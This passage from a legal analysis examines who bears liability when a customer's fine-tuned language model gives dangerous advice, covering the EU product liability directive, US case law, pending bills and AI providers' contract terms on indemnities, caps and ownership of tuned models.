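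The directive has its own rule for modifiers. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, becomes a manufacturer itself. Where product safety rules do not define a substantial modification, the change must do both of the following:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
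- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

This test suits tuned models better than one based on compute, because it depends on whether a change creates danger. A few thousand training examples that make an assistant recommend toxic mixtures would create a new hazard. The condition about foresight is harder to meet, because a developer that sells tuning expects customers to change how the model performs. The insurer's changes may therefore not legally count as substantial.

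The phrase "outside the original manufacturer's control" also favours a customer of hosted tuning. A change is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer makes it, authorises it or consents to it. When the developer runs the training job on its own machines, it is hard to argue that the change happened outside its control. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product, but they lose this defence if the cause was software or a substantial modification within their control. The developer of the claims assistant could not escape liability simply by showing that the base model was safe before tuning.

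With an open-weight model, the customer is much more likely to become the manufacturer, because it trains the downloaded model on rented machines without the developer's involvement. The claimant could argue that a licence permitting changes amounts to the developer's consent. The developer could reply that merely making a change possible is not consent, which is how the directive's introduction treats connections to other companies' components. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This would protect a volunteer but probably not a company that releases weights to promote its paid services.

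A modifier can defend itself by showing that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. If the brakes failed on a delivery van with a new cooling unit, an engineer could check whether the unit was the cause. A tuned model has no such separate parts, so the insurer's best evidence would be that the untuned base model gives the same dangerous advice just as often. It is unclear whether a court would accept a comparison of behaviour as proof about a "part" of the product.

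### Joint liability and evidence

If both the insurer and the developer are liable, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable to the policyholder, so she would not have to work out how much of the harm came from the base model and how much from the claims letters. The insurer and the developer would settle their shares under national law and their contract, but no contract term can limit what they owe her.

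A claimant with no access to a language model's weights, training file or test results would find it difficult to prove that the model was defective. The directive partly addresses this by allowing a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

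Disclosure only covers evidence the defendant has, and some providers store neither conversations nor detailed test results. The presumption applies to a company that withholds evidence, not to one that kept few records. Companies may therefore see an advantage in keeping less, although this would also make it harder to defend themselves.

Courts must also presume a defect in some other situations, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

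| What the policyholder shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use | A defect |
| The product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

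The rule on technical complexity could especially help the policyholder, and the directive's introduction gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. She would still need some evidence that a defect was likely. Repeated runs of her conversation might provide it, and the developer could try to rebut the presumption by running the same test on the base model.

The directive compensates people for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss. If the assistant had wrongly told the policyholder that her policy did not cover the stolen car, she would have to rely on her insurance contract or national negligence law. The EU planned a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

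### Whether bad advice can be a product defect

The policyholder acted on the assistant's words, and the assistant caused no physical injury. Courts in the United States and Europe have been reluctant to apply product liability to information.

In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, that inaccurate advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. A health column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The new directive keeps this distinction, since its introduction excludes information and the content of files such as e-books.

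An American case from 1991, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, had a similar result. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it.

The insurer and the developer would probably cite cases like these. The policyholder could reply that the fault was in the software that generated the advice, because the product's function is to compose a new answer for each user, while a newspaper column is already finished when the printer receives it. The *Winter* court itself mentioned that software might be a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. The policyholder's argument seems stronger for a model that tuning has damaged than for one that repeats a common mistake from the internet, but no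 court has yet applied the new directive to either.

A 2025 ruling in Florida supports her approach. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes how the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* allowed a product liability claim to proceed against the developer of a chatbot. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who used the chatbot heavily, died by suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the app was defective.

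### American rules on components and modified products

In the United States, the states, rather than Congress, make most product liability law, and two of their older doctrines are relevant to a tuned model. Under the *component-parts doctrine*, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made that product defective. The maker is not liable merely for selling a sound component to a company that misuses it.

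*Garcia* is again the nearest case. The judge allowed a component-part claim against Google based on allegations that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) lists Character.AI's bankruptcy among the news of October 2026. Whether the supplier of the underlying model is also liable matters a great deal to anyone with a claim against a company that has run out of money.

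By this standard, the developer of the claims assistant is more exposed to liability on a hosted service than if it had released open weights. It trains the combined model, stores it and runs it for every user, so a court could easily find substantial participation. A developer that only publishes weights takes no part in the customer's training, so the claimant would have to show that the base model itself was defective. Unusual fragility under ordinary tuning might count as a defect, but this is untested.

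The other doctrine, *substantial modification*, often protects the original manufacturer. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court ruled that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, despite evidence that it knew customers were making such changes. Other states protect the manufacturer less if it could have foreseen the modification.

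*Robinson* fits a customer that deliberately trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but it fits the insurer poorly because the insurer did not intend to remove any safeguard and used a tuning service that the developer sold. A later New York case, *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), is closer. In that case, a meat grinder injured a worker after its owner had removed the guard. The court held that a manufacturer may have a duty to warn about the dangers of foreseeable modifications, even when it is not liable for the design. A developer that knows tuning can weaken a model's safety and does not tell its customers would have difficulty defending itself under this rule.

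California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants that "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. It would cover both the developer and the insurer. A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), when it held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about refunds.

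AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another company. Although the insurer could not argue that the assistant acted on its own, it could still argue that nobody in its business would have expected claims letters to affect advice about cleaning products.

No published ruling appears to have decided who is liable when a customer-tuned model behaves unsafely. Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) noted in December 2025 that no court had ruled on liability even for chatbots in general. Predictions about tuned models therefore rest on analogies with machines, books and a few early decisions about chatbots.

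### Proposals in Congress

Congress has considered several liability bills, but none has become law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, deals most directly with modification. It would let individuals and state attorneys general sue developers in federal court for negligent design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product.

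Under a proposed federal bill, *deployers*, the companies that put an AI system to use, could be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). They could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was solvent and available to be sued. A customer of a hosted service makes changes the developer has authorised, so the customer might not be liable under this rule at all. A company that stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model against the terms of its licence would be much more exposed. The bill would place most of the responsibility for hosted tuning on the developer, and the deployer would be liable mainly when the developer could not pay.

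Other proposals address AI companies more generally. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were debating a bill that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). That draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The final wording would determine whether it displaces AB 316, which changes an ordinary rule of litigation.

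Incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers increased the pressure on Congress in the autumn. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Hawley called for new rules at a hearing on 30 September, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Because the bill deals with hacking, it would not help someone injured by bad cleaning advice.

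On 7 October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm their agents cause. The draft might help the policyholder, who is a third party to the tuning contract, but a claims assistant that only answers questions may not count as an agent.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposes template legislation for states that would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless someone else alters the model both substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly liable. Ordinary tuning through the developer's own service is easy to foresee, so the developer would usually remain the manufacturer even if the tuning changed the model substantially.

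A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any version derived from it, for five years after release. This would greatly change the position of open-weight developers, who cannot inspect or recall the versions that customers make. Kahn says strict liability might discourage companies from releasing open models, or push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. For example, a developer that would have to pay for an insurer's mistakes might prefer to sell claims handling itself.

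## How contracts allocate the loss

If the law makes both the developer and the insurer liable, the policyholder can collect her full compensation from either. The contract between the developer and the insurer then largely decides which of them ultimately bears the cost. Standard contracts for AI services put nearly all of it on the customer, in this case the insurer, and some do so without defining a tuned model.

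OpenAI's business agreement is a useful starting point because thousands of organisations have used the company's hosted fine-tuning. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that archives companies' terms, the current version took effect on 1 January 2026. The clauses it quotes on ownership of output and indirect damages match those in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, and its automated summary describes the same limit on liability. The May agreement can still apply to some customers, because OpenAI's updates do not affect order forms that both companies signed before OpenAI announced the change.

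### Who owns the tuned model

Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer keeps its input and owns the output, while OpenAI keeps all rights in its services. The agreement does not define a tuned model, so either side could claim it. The insurer could argue that its letters were input and that the model meets the agreement's full definition of output, "output from the Services based on the Input". OpenAI could reply that the model consists mostly of OpenAI's own weights, and that the agreement elsewhere treats customer-tuned models as part of OpenAI's services. OpenAI's reading seems stronger, because the customer never receives the weights and may not try to extract them.

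Winning this argument could also hurt the insurer. A customer is solely responsible for how it uses output and must cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to output. OpenAI also normally deletes a customer's input and output within 30 days after the agreement ends, so the insurer might lose the model then even if it had proved ownership.

Other companies address tuned models more directly. In its service terms of May 2026, AWS gives customers "exclusive use" of any model they customise on Bedrock. The original model's developer cannot access the customised version, and AWS will access it only to run the service or comply with the law. But AWS also forbids customers to extract weights from its AI services, so the insurer could not take its assistant to another host. Microsoft makes a similar promise of exclusive use in its Azure documentation. A 2024 copy of Google's terms in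 *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, a Japanese developer's guide, gives customers sole access to their tuned versions of Google's models.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, comes closer to granting ownership. Under its terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Cohere makes no claim to changes that result solely from tuning on a customer's data. This is easy to apply to an adapter, but if tuning changes the original weights, the customer's part is only the difference between the tuned and original weights. Either way, the customer still needs Cohere's base model. Together AI has given customers a more practical kind of control by letting them download their tuned models.

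### Warranties and responsibility for answers

OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Otherwise, it provides them "as is" and does not promise accurate output. If OpenAI had skipped the safety test that its fine-tuning guide requires each tuned model to pass, the insurer could argue that the service did not match its documentation. But if the assistant passed the test and later recommended a toxic mixture, the service did what OpenAI had described.

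Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, dated August 2025, do not include even this promise. They require the customer to tell its users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. The insurer would be in breach if it did not give this notice, though a policyholder might well ignore it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere all make the customer responsible for judging whether the output suits its purpose. The responsibility charts left it unclear who should test a tuned model on subjects outside its training data, but OpenAI's contract makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy and appropriateness of output for its use. Between OpenAI and the insurer, the insurer was therefore responsible for testing the assistant on mould. That allocation is reasonable if the customer knows tuning can affect unrelated subjects, but the clause doesn't require OpenAI to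 tell the customer this.

### Indemnities

OpenAI indemnifies customers against third-party intellectual property claims. If a publisher sued the insurer because the assistant had reproduced a copyrighted guide, OpenAI would normally pay for the defence and any damages. It does not offer the same protection against claims that the assistant injured someone.

Fine-tuning can reduce even this protection. OpenAI's *Business Terms* from November 2023 excluded claims arising from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone other than OpenAI, and from training data the customer supplied. The May 2025 agreement lists only "modification" by others, and also excludes claims arising from the customer's content or applications. On a hosted service, OpenAI's machines change the weights, so the insurer could argue that OpenAI made the modification. OpenAI could still rely on the exclusion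 for customer content, because the insurer supplied the letters.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, are more specific than the main agreement and take priority over it. They extend the indemnity to claims that a customer's use of output infringes someone's rights. The customer loses this protection if it had no right to use its fine-tuning files to generate the output, or if it disabled, ignored or did not use any "relevant" citation, filtering or safety features. OpenAI does not explain how to decide which features are relevant, which could cause disputes. For example, an insurer might turn off a violence filter because its letters describe assaults, and this should not affect its indemnity against a copyright claim.

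AWS uses a stricter causal test. It indemnifies customers for the output of its own models, but not if the customer has tuned a model and the infringement would not have happened without the tuning. Suppose 1% of a base model's answers copied protected text, and 20% of the tuned model's answers did. About 19 of every 20 infringing answers would then fall outside AWS's protection, even if the same training would not have increased copying in another base model. OpenAI's main agreement excludes claims only "to the extent" that they arise from the customer's contribution, which gives an arbitrator more room to divide the loss.

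The AWS test is at least practical for a single copied passage, since an investigator can give the base model the same prompt. In August 2026, ConductAtlas recorded that the AI services AWS indemnifies include Nova Forge models, which customers have by definition customised. The indemnity for these models therefore seems to cover mainly infringements that would have happened without the customisation.

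Google Cloud indemnifies customers against claims about the data it used to train its models and about the models' output. Covered services include Gemini, but only in generally available versions. OpenAI also excludes preview features from its indemnities. Companies often launch tuning options as previews, so a customer should check that the tuning feature, as well as the model, is generally available.

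The table compares how the companies treat tuned models.

| Company | Rights in the tuned model | Intellectual-property protection after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not defined | Lost if the customer had no right to the tuning files or ignored relevant safety features |
| AWS, for its own models | Exclusive use | Lost if the infringement would not have happened without the tuning |
| Anthropic, through Bedrock | Not mentioned in the main terms | Excludes claims arising from the customer's modifications or data |
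| Cohere, through Bedrock | No claim to changes made solely by tuning | Excludes copyright claims that result from tuning |
| Google | Sole access, in the 2024 wording | Covers generally available Gemini models |
| Microsoft | Exclusive use | Depends on required precautions, including tests by the customer |

Customers also indemnify providers, and their indemnities are much broader than the providers'. OpenAI's customers must cover third-party claims of any kind related to their applications, their input or the output. Cohere's customers must cover claims connected with using a Cohere model in their applications. Anthropic requires less. Its customers cover claims related to their data or their users' input, and claims about use that breaks Anthropic's rules. Under Anthropic's terms, the insurer could argue that the policyholder's claim concerned the model's answer, not her question. Anthropic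 could reply that the answer was related to both her question and the training letters.

### Caps, suspension and audits

OpenAI and its customer each limit their total liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or indemnities. A separate clause excludes indirect damages, such as lost profits. Anthropic's terms have a similar twelve-month cap that expressly covers negligence and strict product liability.

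These caps apply to both sides but protect OpenAI more. If the assistant injures someone, the insurer's main obligation to OpenAI is an uncapped indemnity, while OpenAI's main obligation to the insurer is a warranty with capped liability.

OpenAI may, but need not, suspend a customer's service in a "Security Emergency", which includes use that could reasonably create a credible risk of harm. Dangerous advice about cleaning products would probably qualify. OpenAI must try to restore service promptly once the customer has resolved the problem. The insurer cannot repair the weights on a hosted service, but it could limit the subjects the assistant discusses. It could also train a new version, though OpenAI's wind-down of fine-tuning will soon remove that option.

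The cost of switching off a dangerous model on AWS may also be a problem. Customers can reserve computing capacity to run a model on Bedrock for a fixed term, and AWS does not let them cancel before the term ends. An insurer that shut down its assistant halfway through the term would keep paying for capacity it might not need.

Once a year, OpenAI's customer can ask for a copy of the latest independent audit of OpenAI's security controls, but the agreement doesn't give the customer the right to see the records of its own training job or the scores from its safety test.

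Some terms could prevent an investigation. Cohere forbids customers from using its products for benchmarking, and comparing base models to find the cause of the advice about mould looks a lot like benchmarking. The ban is presumably meant for competitors, but a cautious insurer would ask Cohere's permission first.

### When the host and the developer are different companies

An insurer that tunes another company's model on Bedrock has to read two sets of terms. AWS's terms cover the service that trains and runs the model, and the developer's terms cover the model. Anthropic and Cohere sell their own models through Bedrock. AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models there, but the customer must also accept Alibaba's licence.

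These contracts leave some losses uncovered. If the insurer's training file caused an Anthropic model to reproduce protected text, Anthropic could exclude the claim as arising from the customer's data. AWS's indemnity for generative AI would not apply either, because it covers Amazon's own models and services. Neither company offers to indemnify the insurer for the policyholder's injury.

The evidence would be split the same way. AWS promises that the developer cannot access the tuned model, and Cohere states that it normally receives no customer data and is not responsible for the host's service. The insurer would have to ask AWS about the training job and the developer about the base model, and these terms do not require the two to investigate together.

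Customers cannot always tell which contract applies from the name of the cloud. AWS also offers Claude Platform on AWS, which runs under Anthropic's terms and sends customers' data to Anthropic for processing outside AWS. Software companies can add terms from other businesses to their own contracts, as Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) do by passing AWS's and the model developers' terms on to Hyland's customers. An insurer that bought a finished assistant from such a company could be bound by terms from three businesses, having dealt directly with only one.

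Developers of open-weight models usually promise even less. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify and sell them. The licence provides the models without warranty and excludes the developer's liability as far as the law allows. A company that offers its own warranty on a modified version must protect the original developer from claims arising from that warranty.

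Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 is more explicit about modifications and harder on customers. The customer owns its modifications but must indemnify Meta against third-party claims related to its use of the model. An insurer that downloaded Llama and fine-tuned it on rented machines could therefore have to pay for Meta's defence, even if the insurer argued that the base model was at fault.

### Who pays for the policyholder's injury

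Suppose the developer of the claims assistant is OpenAI and the May 2025 agreement applies. The insurer has paid $20,000 in fees over the past twelve months. The policyholder sues both companies, a court awards her $90,000 against them jointly, and OpenAI spends $60,000 on lawyers. Leaving aside the insurer's own legal costs, the two companies have a loss of $150,000 to divide.

Between the two companies, the insurer's indemnity comes first. It covers third-party legal proceedings related to a "Customer Application", which means any application that integrates with OpenAI's programming interface, as the assistant does. It also covers claims related to output, which includes the dangerous advice. On a plain reading, the insurer must pay the whole award and OpenAI's reasonable legal fees.

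OpenAI's indemnity does not help the insurer, because the claim does not concern intellectual property. If OpenAI had skipped its documented safety test, the insurer could try to recover some of the money for breach of warranty. It would have to show that the test would have caught the problem, which is doubtful for a question about mould, and could recover at most $20,000.

| OpenAI's conduct | Insurer bears | OpenAI bears |
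|---|---|---|
| It provided the service as documented | $150,000 | Nothing |
| It breached its warranty, and the breach caused the loss | At least $130,000 | At most $20,000 |
| It was grossly negligent | No fixed amount | No cap |

The contract makes the customer pay instead of dividing the award by fault. If OpenAI had given no warning about the risks of tuning, a division by fault that used the two-to-one weighting for conduct would make OpenAI responsible for 13/20 of the award, or $58,500, and the insurer for $31,500.

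The insurer's best argument is that its indemnity does not mention OpenAI's own negligence. California law governs the agreement for customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, while Irish law would apply to a European insurer. In *Rossmoor Sanitation v. Pylon* (1975), California's Supreme Court said that a general indemnity usually does not cover the indemnified party's own active negligence, although the circumstances and the wording can change this. If a court or arbitrator applying California law decided that selling tuning without a warning was active negligence, the insurer might escape the indemnity.

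The clause on indirect damages is also unclear. The 2023 terms exempted indemnities from both the cap and the exclusion of indirect damages, but the May 2025 agreement exempts them only from the cap, so the insurer might argue that some of the money it owes under the indemnity is indirect damages. That argument is weak when applied to the award itself, since the indemnity's purpose is to cover what a third party is owed. OpenAI could also use the clause to contest a warranty claim, by arguing that the insurer's payment to the policyholder is indirect damages.

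The agreement also gives control of the defence to the company that pays the indemnity, so the insurer would choose OpenAI's lawyers and direct their strategy. But the insurer's own best defence might be that OpenAI's base model was unusually fragile, and it could hardly argue that while paying lawyers to deny it for OpenAI. The two companies would probably need separate lawyers and an agreement to settle their differences later.

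OpenAI and the insurer would normally have to settle those differences in arbitration, which is usually private. This may be one reason there are so few public rulings on how such clauses apply to AI.

### What the US government negotiated

In April 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, approved a version of OpenAI's agreement that differs from the standard terms. Under this version, the customer doesn't have to indemnify OpenAI, but promises that its applications will not lead to third-party claims against OpenAI. Liability for breaking that promise would normally fall under the twelve-month cap, so an agency in the insurer's position would owe OpenAI at most $20,000 instead of $150,000.

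OpenAI also accepts that the cap does not apply to injury or death caused by its negligence. If it discontinues a service, it refunds the agency for the unused part. Changes that materially affect the agreement need the agency's signature, whereas ordinary customers accept them by continuing to use the service.

An insurer cannot assume it would get the same terms. According to OpenAI's addendum, it changes clauses that conflict with procurement law, and federal agencies generally cannot promise open-ended indemnities. The government therefore had a legal reason for the changes as well as bargaining power. Still, the agreement shows that OpenAI can sell its services without an uncapped indemnity from the customer.

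The addendum for OpenAI's FedRAMP service, which meets a federal security standard, has a condition that could have prevented the accident. A customer that builds a chat application must restrict the application's answers by topic or base them on trusted documents. It must also moderate the conversations and notify OpenAI of notable spikes in serious abuse. A claims assistant restricted by topic should have declined to discuss mould. The condition costs OpenAI almost nothing and gives the customer a specific task it can carry out.

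### Terms for a tuning contract

A contract for tuning could require the model to pass a test before release. Microsoft's protection against copyright claims is a partial precedent. To keep it, customers that build applications on the Azure OpenAI service have had to test them for copied material, keep a report and give it to Microsoft if someone sues. A tuning contract could extend this approach to safety. The insurer could write 300 questions on subjects its policyholders might raise, and the developer could run them on both the base and tuned models. If none of the tuned model's answers was dangerous, its true rate of dangerous answers to such questions would probably be below 1%. The contract should also state what happens if the model fails, such as retraining at a fixed price or blocking the subject.

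Contracts could borrow wording from the EU's model clauses for buying AI. A group of public buyers, supported by the European Commission, published an updated version in 2025. It has a full set of clauses for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others, covering areas such as risk management, testing, documentation and audits. The clauses are voluntary and leave liability to the main contract. They would therefore help the insurer get evidence from the developer, but would not help divide the loss.

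Contracts also need better terms for notice of changes. OpenAI's standard agreement requires the company to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and customers then have five business days to decide whether to leave. This clause might not cover an update that makes the assistant less safe without reducing its functions. A tuning contract could require 90 days' notice of any change to the weights, filters or safety test. It could also require the developer to keep the old base model available until the insurer has compared it with the new one, unless an urgent safety problem makes this impossible.

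Records are important because either company may need them long after the training. AWS already requires a customer that seeks its indemnity to keep enough records to show that it qualifies. OpenAI's 2023 terms required a party seeking an indemnity to preserve and share the relevant content, but the May 2025 agreement asks only for "reasonable cooperation". The insurer could propose that both companies keep the following for ten years, the usual outer limit for claims under the EU's new product liability directive:

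- the training file, or its digital fingerprint if privacy rules require deletion
- the exact version of the base model, the settings and the random seed
- the tuned weights
- the questions, answers and scores from the release test.

Storage costs are a poor reason to refuse, because the insurer's 6,000 letters and replies contain about 3.3 million tokens, or roughly 13 megabytes of text, and an adapter is small compared with the base model. Privacy is a better reason, but the insurer could keep the file and the developer could keep only the fingerprint.

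The companies could also agree to investigate serious incidents together. The contract might require them to preserve the conversation within a day, rerun it on the base and tuned models within two weeks, and let an independent examiner bound by confidentiality compare the results. It would need an exception to any ban on benchmarking. It should also state that taking part is not an admission of fault, because otherwise each company's lawyers will advise it to cooperate as little as possible.

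Finally, the contract could divide the loss, for example equally when the examiner finds an interaction between the base model and the data, or 65% and 35% if one company also neglected an agreed task. For the $90,000 award, the companies would pay $45,000 each, or $58,500 and $31,500. These percentages are somewhat arbitrary, but companies that agree on them beforehand can avoid an expensive argument about causation. OpenAI, AWS, Anthropic and Cohere have no such clause in their standard terms.

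Such a clause would achieve little if liability were capped at $20,000, so the cap would have to rise as well. Cloud contracts between large companies often include a higher cap for particular risks, especially data breaches, and the parties could add one for injuries caused by a fine-tuned model.

### Insurance and shared fate

The insurer also buys its own liability insurance from another company, its carrier. Ordinary US business liability policies cover bodily injury, and they often cover liability for injuries that the business has taken on from someone else by contract. The carrier might therefore pay both the policyholder's claim and much of what the insurer owes OpenAI.

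That became less certain in January 2026, when Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American carriers, introduced generative AI exclusions that each carrier can choose to use. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A narrower one applies only to personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. If the insurer's own policy included the broad exclusion, the insurer would have made an uncapped promise to OpenAI with no insurance to cover it.

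Specialist policies can fill some of this gap. In 2025, Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Such policies need a measure of expected performance, so insurers could also use the release test in a tuning contract as evidence, although a test limited to claims questions would be a poor basis for insuring advice about mould.

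Google Cloud uses the phrase *shared fate* for a closer relationship between provider and customer. Google says it will help customers carry out their part of the shared responsibility model with secure default settings, ready-made designs and access to insurance. In its Risk Protection Program, customers can share measurements of their cloud security with partner insurers, which use them to price cyber insurance. Google extended the program in 2025 to include some AI risks.

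Despite the name, under "shared fate" Google mostly shares tools and information, while insurers take on the financial risk. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Google Cloud's standard terms still require customers to defend Google against claims over their data and applications. For a tuned model, shared fate could mean that the provider turned on a topic filter by default, ran a broad safety test and gave the scores to the customer's insurer. These measures would have helped the insurer more before the accident than after it.

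### Why providers refuse open-ended liability

Providers have good reasons to limit their liability. A provider that receives $20,000 a year from each customer would need a year's fees from 250 customers to pay one $5 million claim. The provider also does not choose what the customer builds or who uses it, and a claims assistant carries different risks from one that advises on medicines. If providers paid for every accident, customers would have less reason to test their own applications.

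A shared base model makes the problem worse. If a fault in one model led to a $90,000 award at each of 1,000 customers, the awards would total $90 million, against $20 million in annual fees. Ordinary insurance works best when losses are mostly independent, but these would all share a cause. Anthropic's terms describe the limits on liability as an essential basis of the bargain. Without those limits, Anthropic would probably have to charge more or refuse riskier customers.

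These arguments justify a limit, but they do not justify leaving the customer's indemnity unlimited. The insurer cannot inspect the base model, and if the assistant repeats one faulty answer to many policyholders, the resulting claims could far exceed the savings the insurer expected from using it. The insurer is also usually less able than the developer to learn from accidents at other companies.

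The arguments also don't explain why providers treat copyright and injury so differently. OpenAI and AWS offer uncapped indemnities for infringing output, even though a fault in a base model could produce many copyright claims at once. They can do this partly because they choose the original training data and can filter the output for copied text. A developer also chooses the base model's safety training and can measure how much of its effect remains after tuning. It could reasonably start by indemnifying customers, up to a fixed amount, for injuries that the base model would have caused without tuning.

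For interaction effects, a developer could accept a higher cap more easily than unlimited liability. A cap of five times annual fees would let the insurer recover up to $100,000 from the developer, enough to cover a $58,500 share of the award. If each cap applied to all of a customer's claims in a year, the developer could lose at most $100 million a year across 1,000 such customers. The developer could buy insurance against part of that loss, or set a lower combined limit for all customers, who would then have to share the money after a widespread failure.
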